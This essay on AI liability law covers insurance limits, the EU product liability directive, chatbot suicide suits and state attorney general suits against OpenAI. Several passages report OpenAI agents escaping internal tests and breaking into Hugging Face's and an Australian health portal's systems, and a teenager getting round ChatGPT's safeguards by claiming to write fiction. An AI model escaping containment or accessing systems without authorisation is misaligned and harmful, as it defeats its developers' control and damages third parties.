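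CSIS argues that insurers have become the main regulator of AI in the United States, because many businesses can't do what they can't insure. That limit probably applies to a hospital or a small manufacturer that wants to use AI, but frontier developers can raise tens of billions of dollars from investors and operate without insurance. The withdrawal of insurance therefore restrains the companies that use the models more than the companies that build them.

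Anthropic warned in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October for its share sale, that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. In the same passage, quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*, the company added that it may be unable to buy cover for some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all.

The filing shows that insurance can fall short well before a catastrophe. Anthropic's insurance did not cover all of its $1.5 billion settlement with authors, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). Semafor saw this as part of a wider shortage of insurance for AI companies, though insurers also have ordinary reasons to resist paying for a library of pirated books. The hypothetical catastrophe would cost about 13,000 times as much as the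 settlement.

Governments have faced this problem with nuclear power. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) notes that private insurance works best when victims are easy to identify and the harm is easy to quantify, and that the state often has to back it for nuclear accidents. American reactor operators must each buy private insurance and pay into a shared pool after a serious accident. Together these provide roughly $16 billion, less than a thousandth of $20 trillion. Tran also questions whether taxpayers should underwrite a private technology that may not clearly benefit the public. A government that promised to cover AI catastrophes for free would also weaken what little deterrence there is.

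If a law required more insurance than insurers would sell, it would effectively ban training the model. Some of Weil's supporters might accept that because they think nobody should run a risk that no insurer will cover. But an insurer may refuse because it lacks data or capital, so a refusal is weak evidence of how dangerous the model is.

### Europe's new liability rules

The European Union has made it easier to claim damages after an accident. Its revised Product Liability Directive applies to products marketed from 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must show that a defect in the product caused her damage, but she does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order the company to disclose evidence. If the technology makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, they can presume it once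 she has shown that it is likely, though the company can try to rebut the presumption.

In principle, these rules would help the relatives of people who died in an outbreak. A manufacturer remains liable even if a third person, such as the man who made the virus, contributed to the damage. The directive also abolishes countries' option to cap a manufacturer's total liability for deaths and injuries, which the old rules allowed if the cap was at least €70 million. But companies can usually defend themselves by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, which would be an obvious argument for the developer of a new kind of model. Removing the cap also doesn't help the relatives if the company has run out of money.

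The directive provides only compensation, so a small accident in Europe would not make a developer pay for the larger risk it revealed. It also does not require developers to buy insurance. Only natural persons can claim compensation, which would exclude a company in Hugging Face's position.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to cover claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused what the AI system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claimants who cannot use the product rules, such as a business that an AI agent has attacked, must therefore rely on national negligence law.

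## Do lawsuits over present AI harms also lower the risk of a catastrophe?

Weil would make a company pay for the larger danger that a small accident reveals. No court does that yet, but families are already suing AI companies over deaths and mental breakdowns that they blame on chatbots. If those suits make the companies more careful in general, they could also lower the risk of a catastrophe that nobody can sue over.

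### The chatbot suits

Megan Garcia brought the first major case in 2024, suing Google and Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI, over her teenage son's suicide. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with her and several other families.

Most of the later suits are against OpenAI. In August 2025 the parents of sixteen-year-old Adam Raine alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide. Seven more suits followed in November, all about the GPT-4o model. *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* (Batt and Dinçer, 2025) reports that the victims were aged 17 to 48 and either died by suicide or developed delusions after using the model heavily. Batt and Dinçer both work for the Tech Justice Law Project, which helped to file the cases. By February 2026 a California court had ordered that twelve cases be coordinated (National Law Review, *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived*, 2026). The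 request for coordination described eight cases, five of them over deaths and only two involving minors (Reason, *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). Lawyers filed three more suits in October (IT-Online, *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence*, 2026).

Some plaintiffs blame ChatGPT for harm to people other than its user. In Connecticut, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. The widow of a man shot dead at Florida State University says ChatGPT failed to detect the threat from the accused gunman, and a man in North Carolina says it helped his wife plan to poison him, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. Families are also suing over a mass shooting in Canada. Counting Jane Doe's case, OpenAI alone faces about twenty suits. Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbots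 Raise Risks of Opioid-Style Litigation Over Suicides* (2026) describes a similar claim against Google, that its Gemini chatbot encouraged a user to commit a mass shooting and then suicide.

The courts have decided little so far. In Garcia's case, a federal judge in Florida ruled that a chatbot could count as a product, which let her use product liability law. In April 2026 Richard Seeborg, a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled that the suit by Soelberg's estate did not have to be dismissed just because his mother's estate was suing in state court. According to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, he reasoned that whether ChatGPT caused a suicide is a different question from whether it caused a killing. No chatbot case seems to have reached a verdict.

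### Would fixing present harms prevent larger ones?

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on society-wide risks from AI, took the hopeful view in its one-page *Existing Policy Proposals Targeting Present and Future Harms* (2023). It endorsed three policies that people concerned with present harms already supported: legal liability for developers, regulation of how companies train models, and human oversight of automated systems. Liability, for example, could compensate the victims of biased algorithms and also make companies put safety first. Human oversight could catch a biased decision and also let somebody switch off a dangerous system. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) similarly argues against any sharp boundary between research on catastrophic risks and research on other harms.

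Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) distinguishes a decisive catastrophe, which an extremely capable system causes abruptly, from an accumulative one, in which smaller harms weaken society until a shock brings permanent collapse. In Kasirzadeh's accumulative scenario, years of manipulation, surveillance and job losses have destroyed people's trust in each other and in their governments. An AI-driven cyberattack then blacks out power grids on three continents, and governments cannot cooperate well enough to recover. If a catastrophe would happen this way, reducing the smaller harms also makes it less likely.

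One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, as the rapid spread of COVID-19 showed. The pandemic is evidence that shocks spread quickly, but it doesn't show that societies can't recover from them. Her remedies also have little to do with lawsuits, because a judge hearing one family's claim can't put them in place. For accumulative risks she wants a network of bodies that monitor different sectors and share what they find, as financial regulators do. For decisive risks she wants international controls similar to those on nuclear weapons.

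Lawsuits may also miss most of the gradual harm that her argument depends on. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) imagine someone who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each answer is sympathetic and reasonable, but over many sessions the answers make it harder for the user to consider other explanations. They offer this as a possibility to study and do not claim it is common. Such a person could not name a wrongful answer or say when the injury happened. The Raines could sue because, by their account, a similar process ended in a death.

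Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argues in *AI & Child Safety* that companies under pressure over teenage suicides will propose age checks and parental controls, which teenagers get round by lying about their age or moving to worse services. He worries that the company can then say its system worked and blame the child or the parents, and that politicians will lose interest before they have dealt with how persuasive AI affects everybody. Leicht welcomes the attention these cases attract but wants it to lead to broader rules.

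Dean Ball thinks AI safety experts had been neglecting visible harms. He wrote in Hyperdimensional that they had better methods for measuring whether a model could help make a bioweapon than for deciding how a chatbot should treat a troubled teenager. He also noted that neither the EU's AI Act nor Colorado's 2024 law mentioned sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. He argues that courts find such problems because they deal with harms that have happened. This is a good argument for using lawsuits to discover unexpected harms, but it doesn't help with a catastrophe, because the first harm to reach a court would be the catastrophe itself.

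### What did the companies change?

After the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can deteriorate in very long conversations. It introduced parental controls that can alert parents if a child discusses suicide or self-harm, according to Antena 3's *Compania OpenAI a fost dată în judecată pentru omor din culpă*, a Romanian report based on the New York Times. It also said it would estimate users' ages and adjust what ChatGPT says to them. Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025.

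None of these changes concerned dangerous biology, cyberattacks or loss of control. The plaintiffs' demands are similarly specific. Besides age verification, the Raines want measures such as parental consent, automatic refusals to discuss suicide methods, and quarterly audits by an independent monitor. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports that the parents of Habib, a Lebanese boy, want OpenAI to restrict children's access to ChatGPT until someone has independently verified that it is safe.

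Supporters of the hopeful view think independent testing could spread. In Transformer's *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks*, Danny Weiss of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, compares chatbots to car seats, which manufacturers must test before selling them. He thinks asking what harm a product does would benefit everyone, not just children. The benefit depends on what the auditor has to look for, because someone checking whether ChatGPT verifies ages would have no reason to ask it about viruses.

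Fixing the problem with long conversations is more likely to serve both purposes. If a model's refusals wear down over weeks of talk about suicide, they may also wear down when someone keeps asking about pathogens. Adam Raine reportedly also got round ChatGPT's safeguards by saying he was writing fiction, and a person who wants to make a weapon can try the same trick. Training a model to withstand such pressure on every subject would reduce both dangers, but a company can instead improve only its answers about suicide. The suits have certainly changed how chatbots treat teenagers, though there seems to be no public evidence that they led OpenAI to make the broader change.

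### Do lawsuits reveal what companies know?

The allegations most relevant to catastrophic risk concern how OpenAI tested GPT-4o. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, reports that the Raines and other plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of squeezing months of planned safety evaluation into one week so that it could launch a day before a Google product. They say its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally overruled staff who wanted more time to try to make the model misbehave. If this is true, the same haste could let through a model that helps people make weapons.

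The plaintiffs made these claims in their initial complaints, before a court could have ordered OpenAI to hand anything over. The suits have publicised the claims but not yet proved them. OpenAI says it tested GPT-4o thoroughly before and after release. A trial might resolve the dispute, whereas a settlement like Garcia's can leave a company's files private.

Lawsuits have brought out such evidence in other industries, and Ramakrishnan cites research showing that private litigants helped to prompt car recalls. According to Psychiatric Times (2026), chatbot plaintiffs are likely to argue that companies concealed what they knew about risks. Plaintiffs made the same argument in social media cases, two of which Meta had just lost before juries. But plaintiffs will need experts to explain the files. Many independent testers used to work for AI companies, may still own shares in them, and rely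 on their permission to test models.

Lawsuits can also discourage a company from investigating dangers, which is Ramakrishnan's main worry. A company that studies a risk creates evidence that it knew about the risk, which can expose it to punitive damages. Makers of toxic chemicals have the same incentive, but regulators can order them to run tests. He argues that the effect is worse for frontier AI because society depends on the developers themselves to discover what their models can do.

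The threat of lawsuits may even encourage companies to release models in riskier ways. A company that runs a model on its own computers may have records showing that a criminal used it. If the company instead lets everyone download the model, victims will find it much harder to prove which model the criminal used, and therefore harder to sue the company.

Nobody seems to have shown that AI companies are avoiding safety research for fear of creating evidence for plaintiffs. While the Raine case was pending, OpenAI published an estimate that, in a given week, 0.07% of its users show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% talk about suicide. With about 800 million users, that would be more than half a million and more than a million people, respectively. The threat of lawsuits did not stop OpenAI from publishing figures that plaintiffs could use. But Doe's case is strong largely because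 OpenAI's own systems flagged her ex-boyfriend's account, and a cynical lawyer might conclude that it is safer for a company not to look for such warning signs.

### Would the precedents carry over?

The Florida ruling that a chatbot can be a product is of limited use against catastrophes. It does not bind the California court handling the coordinated cases, where OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service". Ramakrishnan points out that product law applies only when a company sells or distributes something. It would not cover cases where a thief steals a model from the developer and uses it to kill people, or where an agent escapes while the company is using it internally. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in an internal test. Ordinary negligence law can cover these cases.

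Families often want the stricter rules of product law because these can spare them from proving carelessness. For harms too large to pay for, Ramakrishnan thinks stricter rules could make companies less careful. In one of his examples, a company worth $5 billion could cause a catastrophe that does $200 billion of damage, and it can choose between three safety programmes:

| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm to everyone | Company's expected cost if it is always liable |
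|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $205 million |

The last column adds the price of each programme to the expected loss, which is the chance of losing the whole $5 billion multiplied by that amount. If the company must pay whenever a catastrophe happens, the basic programme is cheapest. If a court would instead excuse the company for having adopted the advanced programme, the company would choose that one, because it would cost $50 million with no liability. Ramakrishnan says a negligence rule would also encourage the comprehensive programme, but his figures do not support this. The company would have to spend $190 million more than on the basic programme to avoid an expected loss of $50 million. A negligence rule therefore leads to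 better precautions only when they are fairly cheap.

OpenAI's defence in *Raine* could also set a precedent that helps developers. OpenAI blames Adam's death on his "misuse" of ChatGPT, in breach of its terms. The man in the earlier example who uses a chatbot to make a virus would be breaking the terms too. His victims would not have misused the chatbot, so the defence should be weaker against them, but a developer would probably still use it to argue that he alone caused their deaths.

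AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* warns that judges with little technical knowledge could make decisions that shape AI in unintended ways. A rule written for a chatbot that talks to a teenager might work very badly for an agent that operates computers.

### California's bar on blaming the AI

California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, applies more directly to agents. It bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Without this rule, a company whose agent had broken into a hospital's computers might argue that the agent acted on its own and nobody at the company was responsible.

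The rule leaves companies their other defences. They can still argue that the system did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that somebody else was at least as much to blame. The rule also gives nobody a new right to sue, so a person who is merely at risk gains nothing from it directly.

The rule may not change many cases either. Ramakrishnan looked for an AI company that had answered an injury claim by saying that nobody could have predicted or prevented its model's behaviour. He found none, because the companies all said they had taken reasonable care. He thinks a jury would punish a company for releasing a model it admitted it couldn't control. The rule probably matters most for a future accident in which an agent does something its developer really did not expect. It rules out that excuse in advance, but no court seems to have tested it in such a case.

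### Could a duty to warn help?

A precedent from the shooting cases might do more to prevent people from misusing AI. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who learns that a patient seriously threatens someone must take reasonable steps to protect the victim. Lawfare considers whether a similar duty could apply to AI companies, which may learn from conversations that a user is dangerous. It also considers how courts could reconcile that duty with users' privacy. In the Canadian cases, OpenAI told a federal court on 18 November that it should not have to meet the standard for psychotherapists (Field 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*).

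If the families win, companies would have a reason to examine the accounts they flag and report credible threats to the police. The same staff and procedures could catch someone trying to make a virus. Doe's case suggests the two kinds of threat overlap, because OpenAI's systems had allegedly flagged "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity by a man who was harassing her.

California's courts later limited the therapist's duty. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), the county had released a young man who had threatened to kill an unnamed child in his neighbourhood, and who then killed one. The state's Supreme Court held that officials had no duty to warn the neighbourhood, because he had not threatened an identifiable victim. A person planning a pandemic has no identifiable victim either. A duty to inform the police would avoid this problem, but a court would have to create it. Such a duty would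 also do nothing about a user who runs a downloaded model on his own computer, or an agent that escapes without any user's help.

### Has anyone sued over an AI break-in?

The closest loss-of-control equivalent to the chatbot suits would be a suit by an organisation whose systems AI agents had broken into. No such organisation appears to have sued over the intrusions of 2026. Hugging Face said it would not sue for now, and the groups that have sued OpenAI over its agents were not victims themselves. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over agents that visited its online shop disguised as human customers. But Perplexity's agents were allegedly doing what the company wanted, so that case is about competition between businesses, not loss of control.

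The law may not encourage such claims. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that repeatedly enters someone's database without damaging anything, forcing the owner to spend a lot of money investigating. He thinks existing tort law would not compensate the owner, and cites *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), in which the California Supreme Court rejected Intel's claim over unwanted emails that had not harmed its computers. He suggests that courts could create a new duty for developers, modelled on the computer-crime statute. Hugging Face has a stronger claim than the imaginary owner if rebuilding its machines counts as damage. But no one has yet brought the kind of lawsuit that would bear most directly on loss of control, and the chatbot suits have not made it easier to bring one.

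### Do the suits build political support?

Lawsuits over present harms may reduce catastrophic risk more through politics than through the courts. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that warnings about extinction have not led to lasting public pressure, partly because people avoid thinking about death and cannot connect the warnings to their own lives. It recommends talking about concrete harms instead. Parents who testify about a child's death are describing such a harm, and Weiss says that concern about children has made safety part of a debate that used to be mainly about beating China.

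There is already some evidence against Leicht's fear that child safety will always end in narrow fixes. Heat Initiative, a children's safety group, is one of the four nonprofits asking a San Francisco court to freeze frontier development, and some states now combine complaints about children with demands about AI systems that improve themselves. But Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, worries that legislators will produce a patchwork of laws, each aimed at a different risk. He would prefer federal rules on transparency and audits that include children's safety, and no lawsuit can produce those by itself.

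## What can state attorneys general do before anyone is hurt?

A state attorney general, the state's chief lawyer, can sue before anyone is injured and without a client, while a family suing over a chatbot must have lost something first. Ten states sued OpenAI between June and November 2026, and all of them want courts to control how the company develops its next models.

### Why a state needs no injured client

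Suppose a company advertises a lock as burglar-proof, knowing that anybody can open it with a paper clip. Before the first burglary, a customer has lost at most the price of the lock. But the company broke the law when it published the advertisement, so the state can sue at once. Every American state has a statute against unfair or deceptive business practices that its attorney general can enforce in this way.

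The same reasoning applies to a developer that makes false promises about safety. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control, but that in the weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion it ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. If he is right, OpenAI misled the public whether or not the agents went on to attack anyone.

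But a ban on deception doesn't stop a company from doing something dangerous if it is honest about the danger. The lock company could comply by admitting that its lock is useless. A developer that warns everybody that its next model might kill them has deceived nobody, but the warning doesn't make the model safer. States therefore also claim that the company's conduct is unfair in itself or a public nuisance.

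A state can sue over a public nuisance without the special injury that a private person would need. Courts can stop a nuisance before it does any damage. In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), the Illinois Supreme Court upheld an order closing a chemical waste site above an abandoned coal mine, because experts had testified that the ground would probably sink and let the chemicals escape. The court required a high probability of harm. One judge added that a lower probability should be enough if the harm would be severe, which is close to what Germany's Constitutional Court said in the collider case.

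A state can also sue to protect the welfare of its residents as a whole, a power called *parens patriae* ("parent of the country"). In *Alfred L. Snapp & Son v. Puerto Rico* (1982), the US Supreme Court said that a state cannot use this power merely to pursue a few people's private claims. It needs an interest of its own, such as the general health of its population, and the threat must affect a substantial part of that population. Tamlyn Hunt's case was weakened because everyone else in Hawaii shared his danger, but a state's case depends on the danger being widespread.

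This power lets a state sue but doesn't lower its burden of proof. In 1901 the Supreme Court let Missouri sue over a new canal that carried Chicago's sewage towards St Louis's drinking water. Five years later Missouri lost, because it could not prove that the sewage had spread typhoid.

Attorneys general can also demand documents before they sue, whereas a private plaintiff can normally demand information only once a lawsuit is under way. Bonta served a subpoena on OpenAI in October, IBTimes UK reported, and his figure of more than 80 losses of control came from what the company told his office. He complains that OpenAI otherwise sent mostly public material and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

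### Florida's suit

On 1 June 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, filed the first lawsuit by a state against OpenAI and also sued Sam Altman personally. His ten claims include public nuisance, and he seeks penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

Much of the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) concerns people who have already been harmed. It describes Adam Raine's suicide, the shooting at Florida State University, and the death of Sam Nelson, a Texas teenager whom ChatGPT allegedly told that he could safely combine the supplement kratom with Xanax.

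Uthmeier cites catastrophic risk to argue that OpenAI knew its technology was dangerous. He quotes Altman's fear of an AI that could design new pathogens, and lists the gas masks and other supplies that Altman has said he keeps in case AI attacks. He also alleges that OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to a team working on the control of advanced AI but gave it 1% or 2%. Hunt complained about the same promise, but the judge did not consider it because Hunt lacked standing. Uthmeier can raise it without showing that it mattered to any particular Floridian.

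Still, catastrophic risk is not the case's main subject. Uthmeier lists ten unfair practices under his first claim. Five of the items mention children, and only the missing warnings and inadequate safety testing could easily apply to a pandemic or an escaped AI agent.

OpenAI tried to move the case to federal court. Uthmeier had cited federal rules on children's privacy, but only as evidence of public policy, and had said he was making no federal claim. Judge Aileen Cannon sent the case back to state court (Dickerson 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, 14 September).

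Two weeks later Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction while the case continues. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* lists six orders he wants. Five concern the existing product. For example, OpenAI would have to stop offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida and stop describing it as safe. The sixth would bar the company from developing any AI model without independent safeguards and approval, which, read literally, would apply even to a spam filter.

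Uthmeier's evidence for this order includes the Hugging Face intrusion and OpenAI agents' unauthorised access to an Australian government health portal. He also quotes people at OpenAI, as the nonprofits later did in San Francisco. According to Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI*, he cites Paul Christiano, who had recently joined OpenAI's board. Christiano sees a meaningful risk of irreversible loss of control in the very near term and thinks OpenAI is not on track to make that risk acceptable. Uthmeier also cites Altman, who had told the UN Security Council that OpenAI should not train models without an extremely strong case that people can control them. Uthmeier wrote that the executives had asked the government to "tie them to the mast" and that he was answering their cry for help.

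Uthmeier argues that Florida's statute requires him to show only a clear legal right to the order, which he can do by showing that he will probably win. If the judge agrees, Uthmeier will not have to prove that a disaster is close.

OpenAI replied that it had paused training of its most capable models three days before the motion and would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. It also said that it wanted rules for the whole industry, not just one company. The pause makes the order look less urgent, but OpenAI can end the pause whenever it likes, whereas under the order it would need somebody else's approval to resume training. No ruling on the motion seems to have been reported.

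### Eight more states

On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. They say the company designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence. Reuters reported that they accuse OpenAI of misleading consumers and creating a public nuisance, and that they want penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. They also want courts to stop OpenAI from building self-improving models unless the company can ensure their alignment with human values.

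OpenAI responded that it had built age-specific protections that many other AI products lack, citing ChatGPT's parental controls and break reminders, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The response concerns children and does not address self-improving models.

The states had good reason to lead with harm to children. Meta had recently agreed to settle claims about social media and young people for $16.7 billion, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026), a post on a blog that tracks AI lawsuits. Judges and juries also understand a teenager's death much more readily than the danger of a model that designs its successor.

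### Does the order fit the wrong?

Florida and the eight states use claims about identified victims to support demands about a risk that has no identifiable victim. This gets the demands before a judge, but the judge may then ask how they relate to the claims, because courts usually limit an injunction to what will correct the violation they have found.

If a judge in Iowa found that ChatGPT encouraged teenagers to harm themselves, she could reasonably order age checks or independent tests of how the chatbot responds to distressed users. A ban on self-improving models would be harder to justify, because a model can write code for its successor without interacting with teenagers.

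The states can reply that the same carelessness causes both dangers. This argument works fairly well for Florida, because Uthmeier repeats the Raines' allegation that OpenAI rushed its safety testing of GPT-4o, the model their son used. If a court accepts that rushed testing contributed to a death, an order for independent testing of the next model would correct the fault it found. It is harder to connect rushed testing to self-improvement.

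The eight states' demand is also weak because there is no agreed way to tell whether a model is aligned with human values, and few researchers would claim they can ensure it. A court that granted the demand would therefore be either imposing a ban without saying so or giving OpenAI an instruction too vague to enforce.

A settlement could also help families without limiting future research. OpenAI could offer better parental controls and a large payment. An attorney general who had won that much for families would have little reason to hold out for the research limit, which is probably the part of the case most likely to fail at trial.

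In California's case, the remedy would match the alleged wrong more closely, because Bonta's complaint is about the testing itself. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his office's claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", given that OpenAI chose to test dangerous models in a flawed environment. If the wrong is unsafe testing, the obvious remedy is an order to contain and monitor tests properly, which would protect organisations that no agent has attacked yet.

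| Suit | Main wrong alleged | What the state wants for future models |
|---|---|---|
| Florida, June 2026 | OpenAI sold an unsafe chatbot and misled people about it | No new models without independent safeguards and approval |
| Eight states, October 2026 | The same | No self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure they are aligned |
| California, November 2026 | OpenAI tested dangerous models carelessly and misled people about its safeguards | Safer development and testing |

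The nuisance claims differ in the same way. In 2021 the Oklahoma Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, holding that the state's nuisance law did not cover making and selling lawful products. OpenAI could use that reasoning against claims about ChatGPT, although the decision would not bind courts in other states. The reasoning would help much less against Bonta, because agents that break into strangers' computers are more like sewage flowing downriver than a product on a shelf.

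Bonta will still have to show that the danger outweighs the social value of what OpenAI was doing. He describes the activity as unsafe testing, which has little value. OpenAI can describe it as finding out how well its models can hack, which it can hardly do with all their refusals switched on. His case also addresses only part of the catastrophic risk, because better containment would not stop a released chatbot from helping someone make a virus.

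### What would the penalties be?

California's penalty is $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two OpenAI entities that Bonta named, the total would be $400,000, a trivial sum for a company that investors value in the hundreds of billions. But California courts can also count a company's misleading statements as violations. In 2022 a state appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh, based mostly on the number of misleading materials it had distributed.

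The penalty therefore depends more on how many people a company misled than on how much danger it created. A developer that ran a reckless experiment and told the public nothing would owe little under this method.

States have an advantage over private plaintiffs if a company goes bankrupt. Chat GPT Is Eating the World counted around 80 injury and state suits against OpenAI by mid-October, and suggested that OpenAI's lawyers should be considering bankruptcy. American bankruptcy law generally freezes private lawsuits, but it lets a government continue a case to protect public safety. The state could still get its injunction, though it would have to wait with other creditors to collect penalties.

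### Limits on what one state can do

A Florida judge can give orders to OpenAI because the company does business in Florida. But injunctions under Uthmeier's statute are "effective throughout the state", as Tom's Hardware points out, and OpenAI does not need to train models there. That limit allows an order about selling ChatGPT to Florida teenagers, but probably not one about developing models. OpenAI could also argue that the Constitution restricts one state's power to govern business in another.

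California is better placed because OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco, but the state also has the most to lose. The Los Angeles Times cites a report that California had attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. This money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta sued anyway, but a later attorney general might hesitate to seek an order that would drive such companies away, and a judge might hesitate to grant one.

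Most states elect their attorneys general, so politics affects which cases they bring. Uthmeier, whom Governor Ron DeSantis had appointed, was running for the office when he filed his motion, according to WLRN's *Florida GOP sues to block Democratic ad, but judge declines immediate ban* (2026). Six of the eight states that sued in October were about to elect an attorney general. Elections can encourage officials to act on a danger that worries voters, even if it has no victims. They can also reward officials more for announcing a case than for doing the years of work needed to win it, and a successor may drop a case the public has lost interest in.

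Attorneys general from both parties have sued. Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, while Arizona's and California's are Democrats. Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech* describes DeSantis as at odds with President Trump, who signed an order in December 2025 calling for a "minimally burdensome" national standard for AI. Trump cannot order Uthmeier to drop a case, just as he could not order Mobley to. Congress could weaken these cases by passing a law that overrides state law. Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'* reports that Kansas's attorney general, Kris Kobach, gave the lack of federal legislation as a reason to sue.

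Expertise is another problem. PYMNTS's *Eight States Bring Parallel Lawsuits Against OpenAI Over Safety Issues* reported that at least six of the states had previously hired outside law firms to sue technology companies. Outside lawyers can prove that an advertisement was false, but it takes engineers to decide whether a test environment would contain a more capable model. A court that ordered OpenAI to improve its testing would need engineers for as long as the order lasted.

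None of these suits targets OpenAI's competitors, either. OpenAI calls this unfair, but the stronger objection, which Judge Otake made to Hunt's case, is that restraining one company may not make the public much safer. OpenAI also reported many of the incidents that the states now cite, and suing only the company that disclosed most could lead other companies to disclose less.

### Charities have no identifiable claimant either

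Charity law has dealt for centuries with wrongs that have no individual claimant. Suppose a woman leaves money to relieve poverty in Baltimore and the trustees spend it on themselves. They have cheated the city's poor, but no particular poor person was entitled to any of the money. Normally, then, none of them can sue, and the attorney general sues on their behalf.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that promised to develop AI to benefit "humanity as a whole", so its beneficiaries include nearly everybody who might die in an AI catastrophe. When it planned to become a more ordinary company, Elon Musk, who had given it $44 million, sued to stop the change. In March 2025 Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, a federal judge in California, refused him a preliminary injunction. She doubted that he had standing for most of his claims, according to The Obsolete Newsletter. Musk claimed that he had given the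 money on condition that OpenAI remain a nonprofit, but she called the evidence for this a toss-up because no written agreement recorded the condition.

Yet she wrote that if his gift had created a charitable trust, and OpenAI had breached it, the balance of fairness would favour stopping the change. So Musk might have had a good case but been the wrong person to bring it. She noted repeatedly that the attorneys general of California and Delaware could sue, because statutes authorise them to. Michael Dorff, a law professor at UCLA, told the newsletter that this power was not new, but that it was unusual that an attorney general might use it.

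Neither had to go to trial. In May 2025, after talks with both offices, OpenAI abandoned its plan to end the nonprofit's control. In October that year the two attorneys general let a revised restructuring go ahead on several conditions:

- The nonprofit can appoint and remove the directors of the new company.
- On questions of safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and not its shareholders' financial interests.
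- A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can require precautions, up to stopping the release of a model.
- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance about major changes to how it is governed.

No private plaintiff has obtained anything comparable from a frontier developer. Because the attorneys general were protecting the charity's purpose, they did not have to show that a catastrophe was likely or that it threatened anyone in particular.

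Despite doubts about his standing, Musk's own case reached a jury in the spring of 2026. It also helped a public enforcer. In Florida's complaint, Uthmeier quotes two things that came up at the trial: a former board member's testimony about a "culture of lying" at OpenAI, and a diary in which its president, Greg Brockman, wondered how he might make a billion dollars.

Charity law gives attorneys general no such control over Google, Meta or SpaceX, which never promised to run their businesses as charities. Even at OpenAI, it works slowly. The agents attacked Hugging Face less than nine months after the restructuring, during a test of unreleased models, so the committee's power to stop a release would not have prevented the attack. When Bonta sued that November, he relied on consumer and nuisance law rather than his power over charities. It is probably easier to prove that OpenAI's agents broke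 into other people's computers than that its directors failed in their duty to humanity.

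## What do AI safety laws let regulators enforce before harm occurs?

To win his case, Rob Bonta has to persuade a judge that OpenAI's testing was a public nuisance or that the company misled people about it. If a law specified how developers must run such tests, he would only need to show that OpenAI had broken it.

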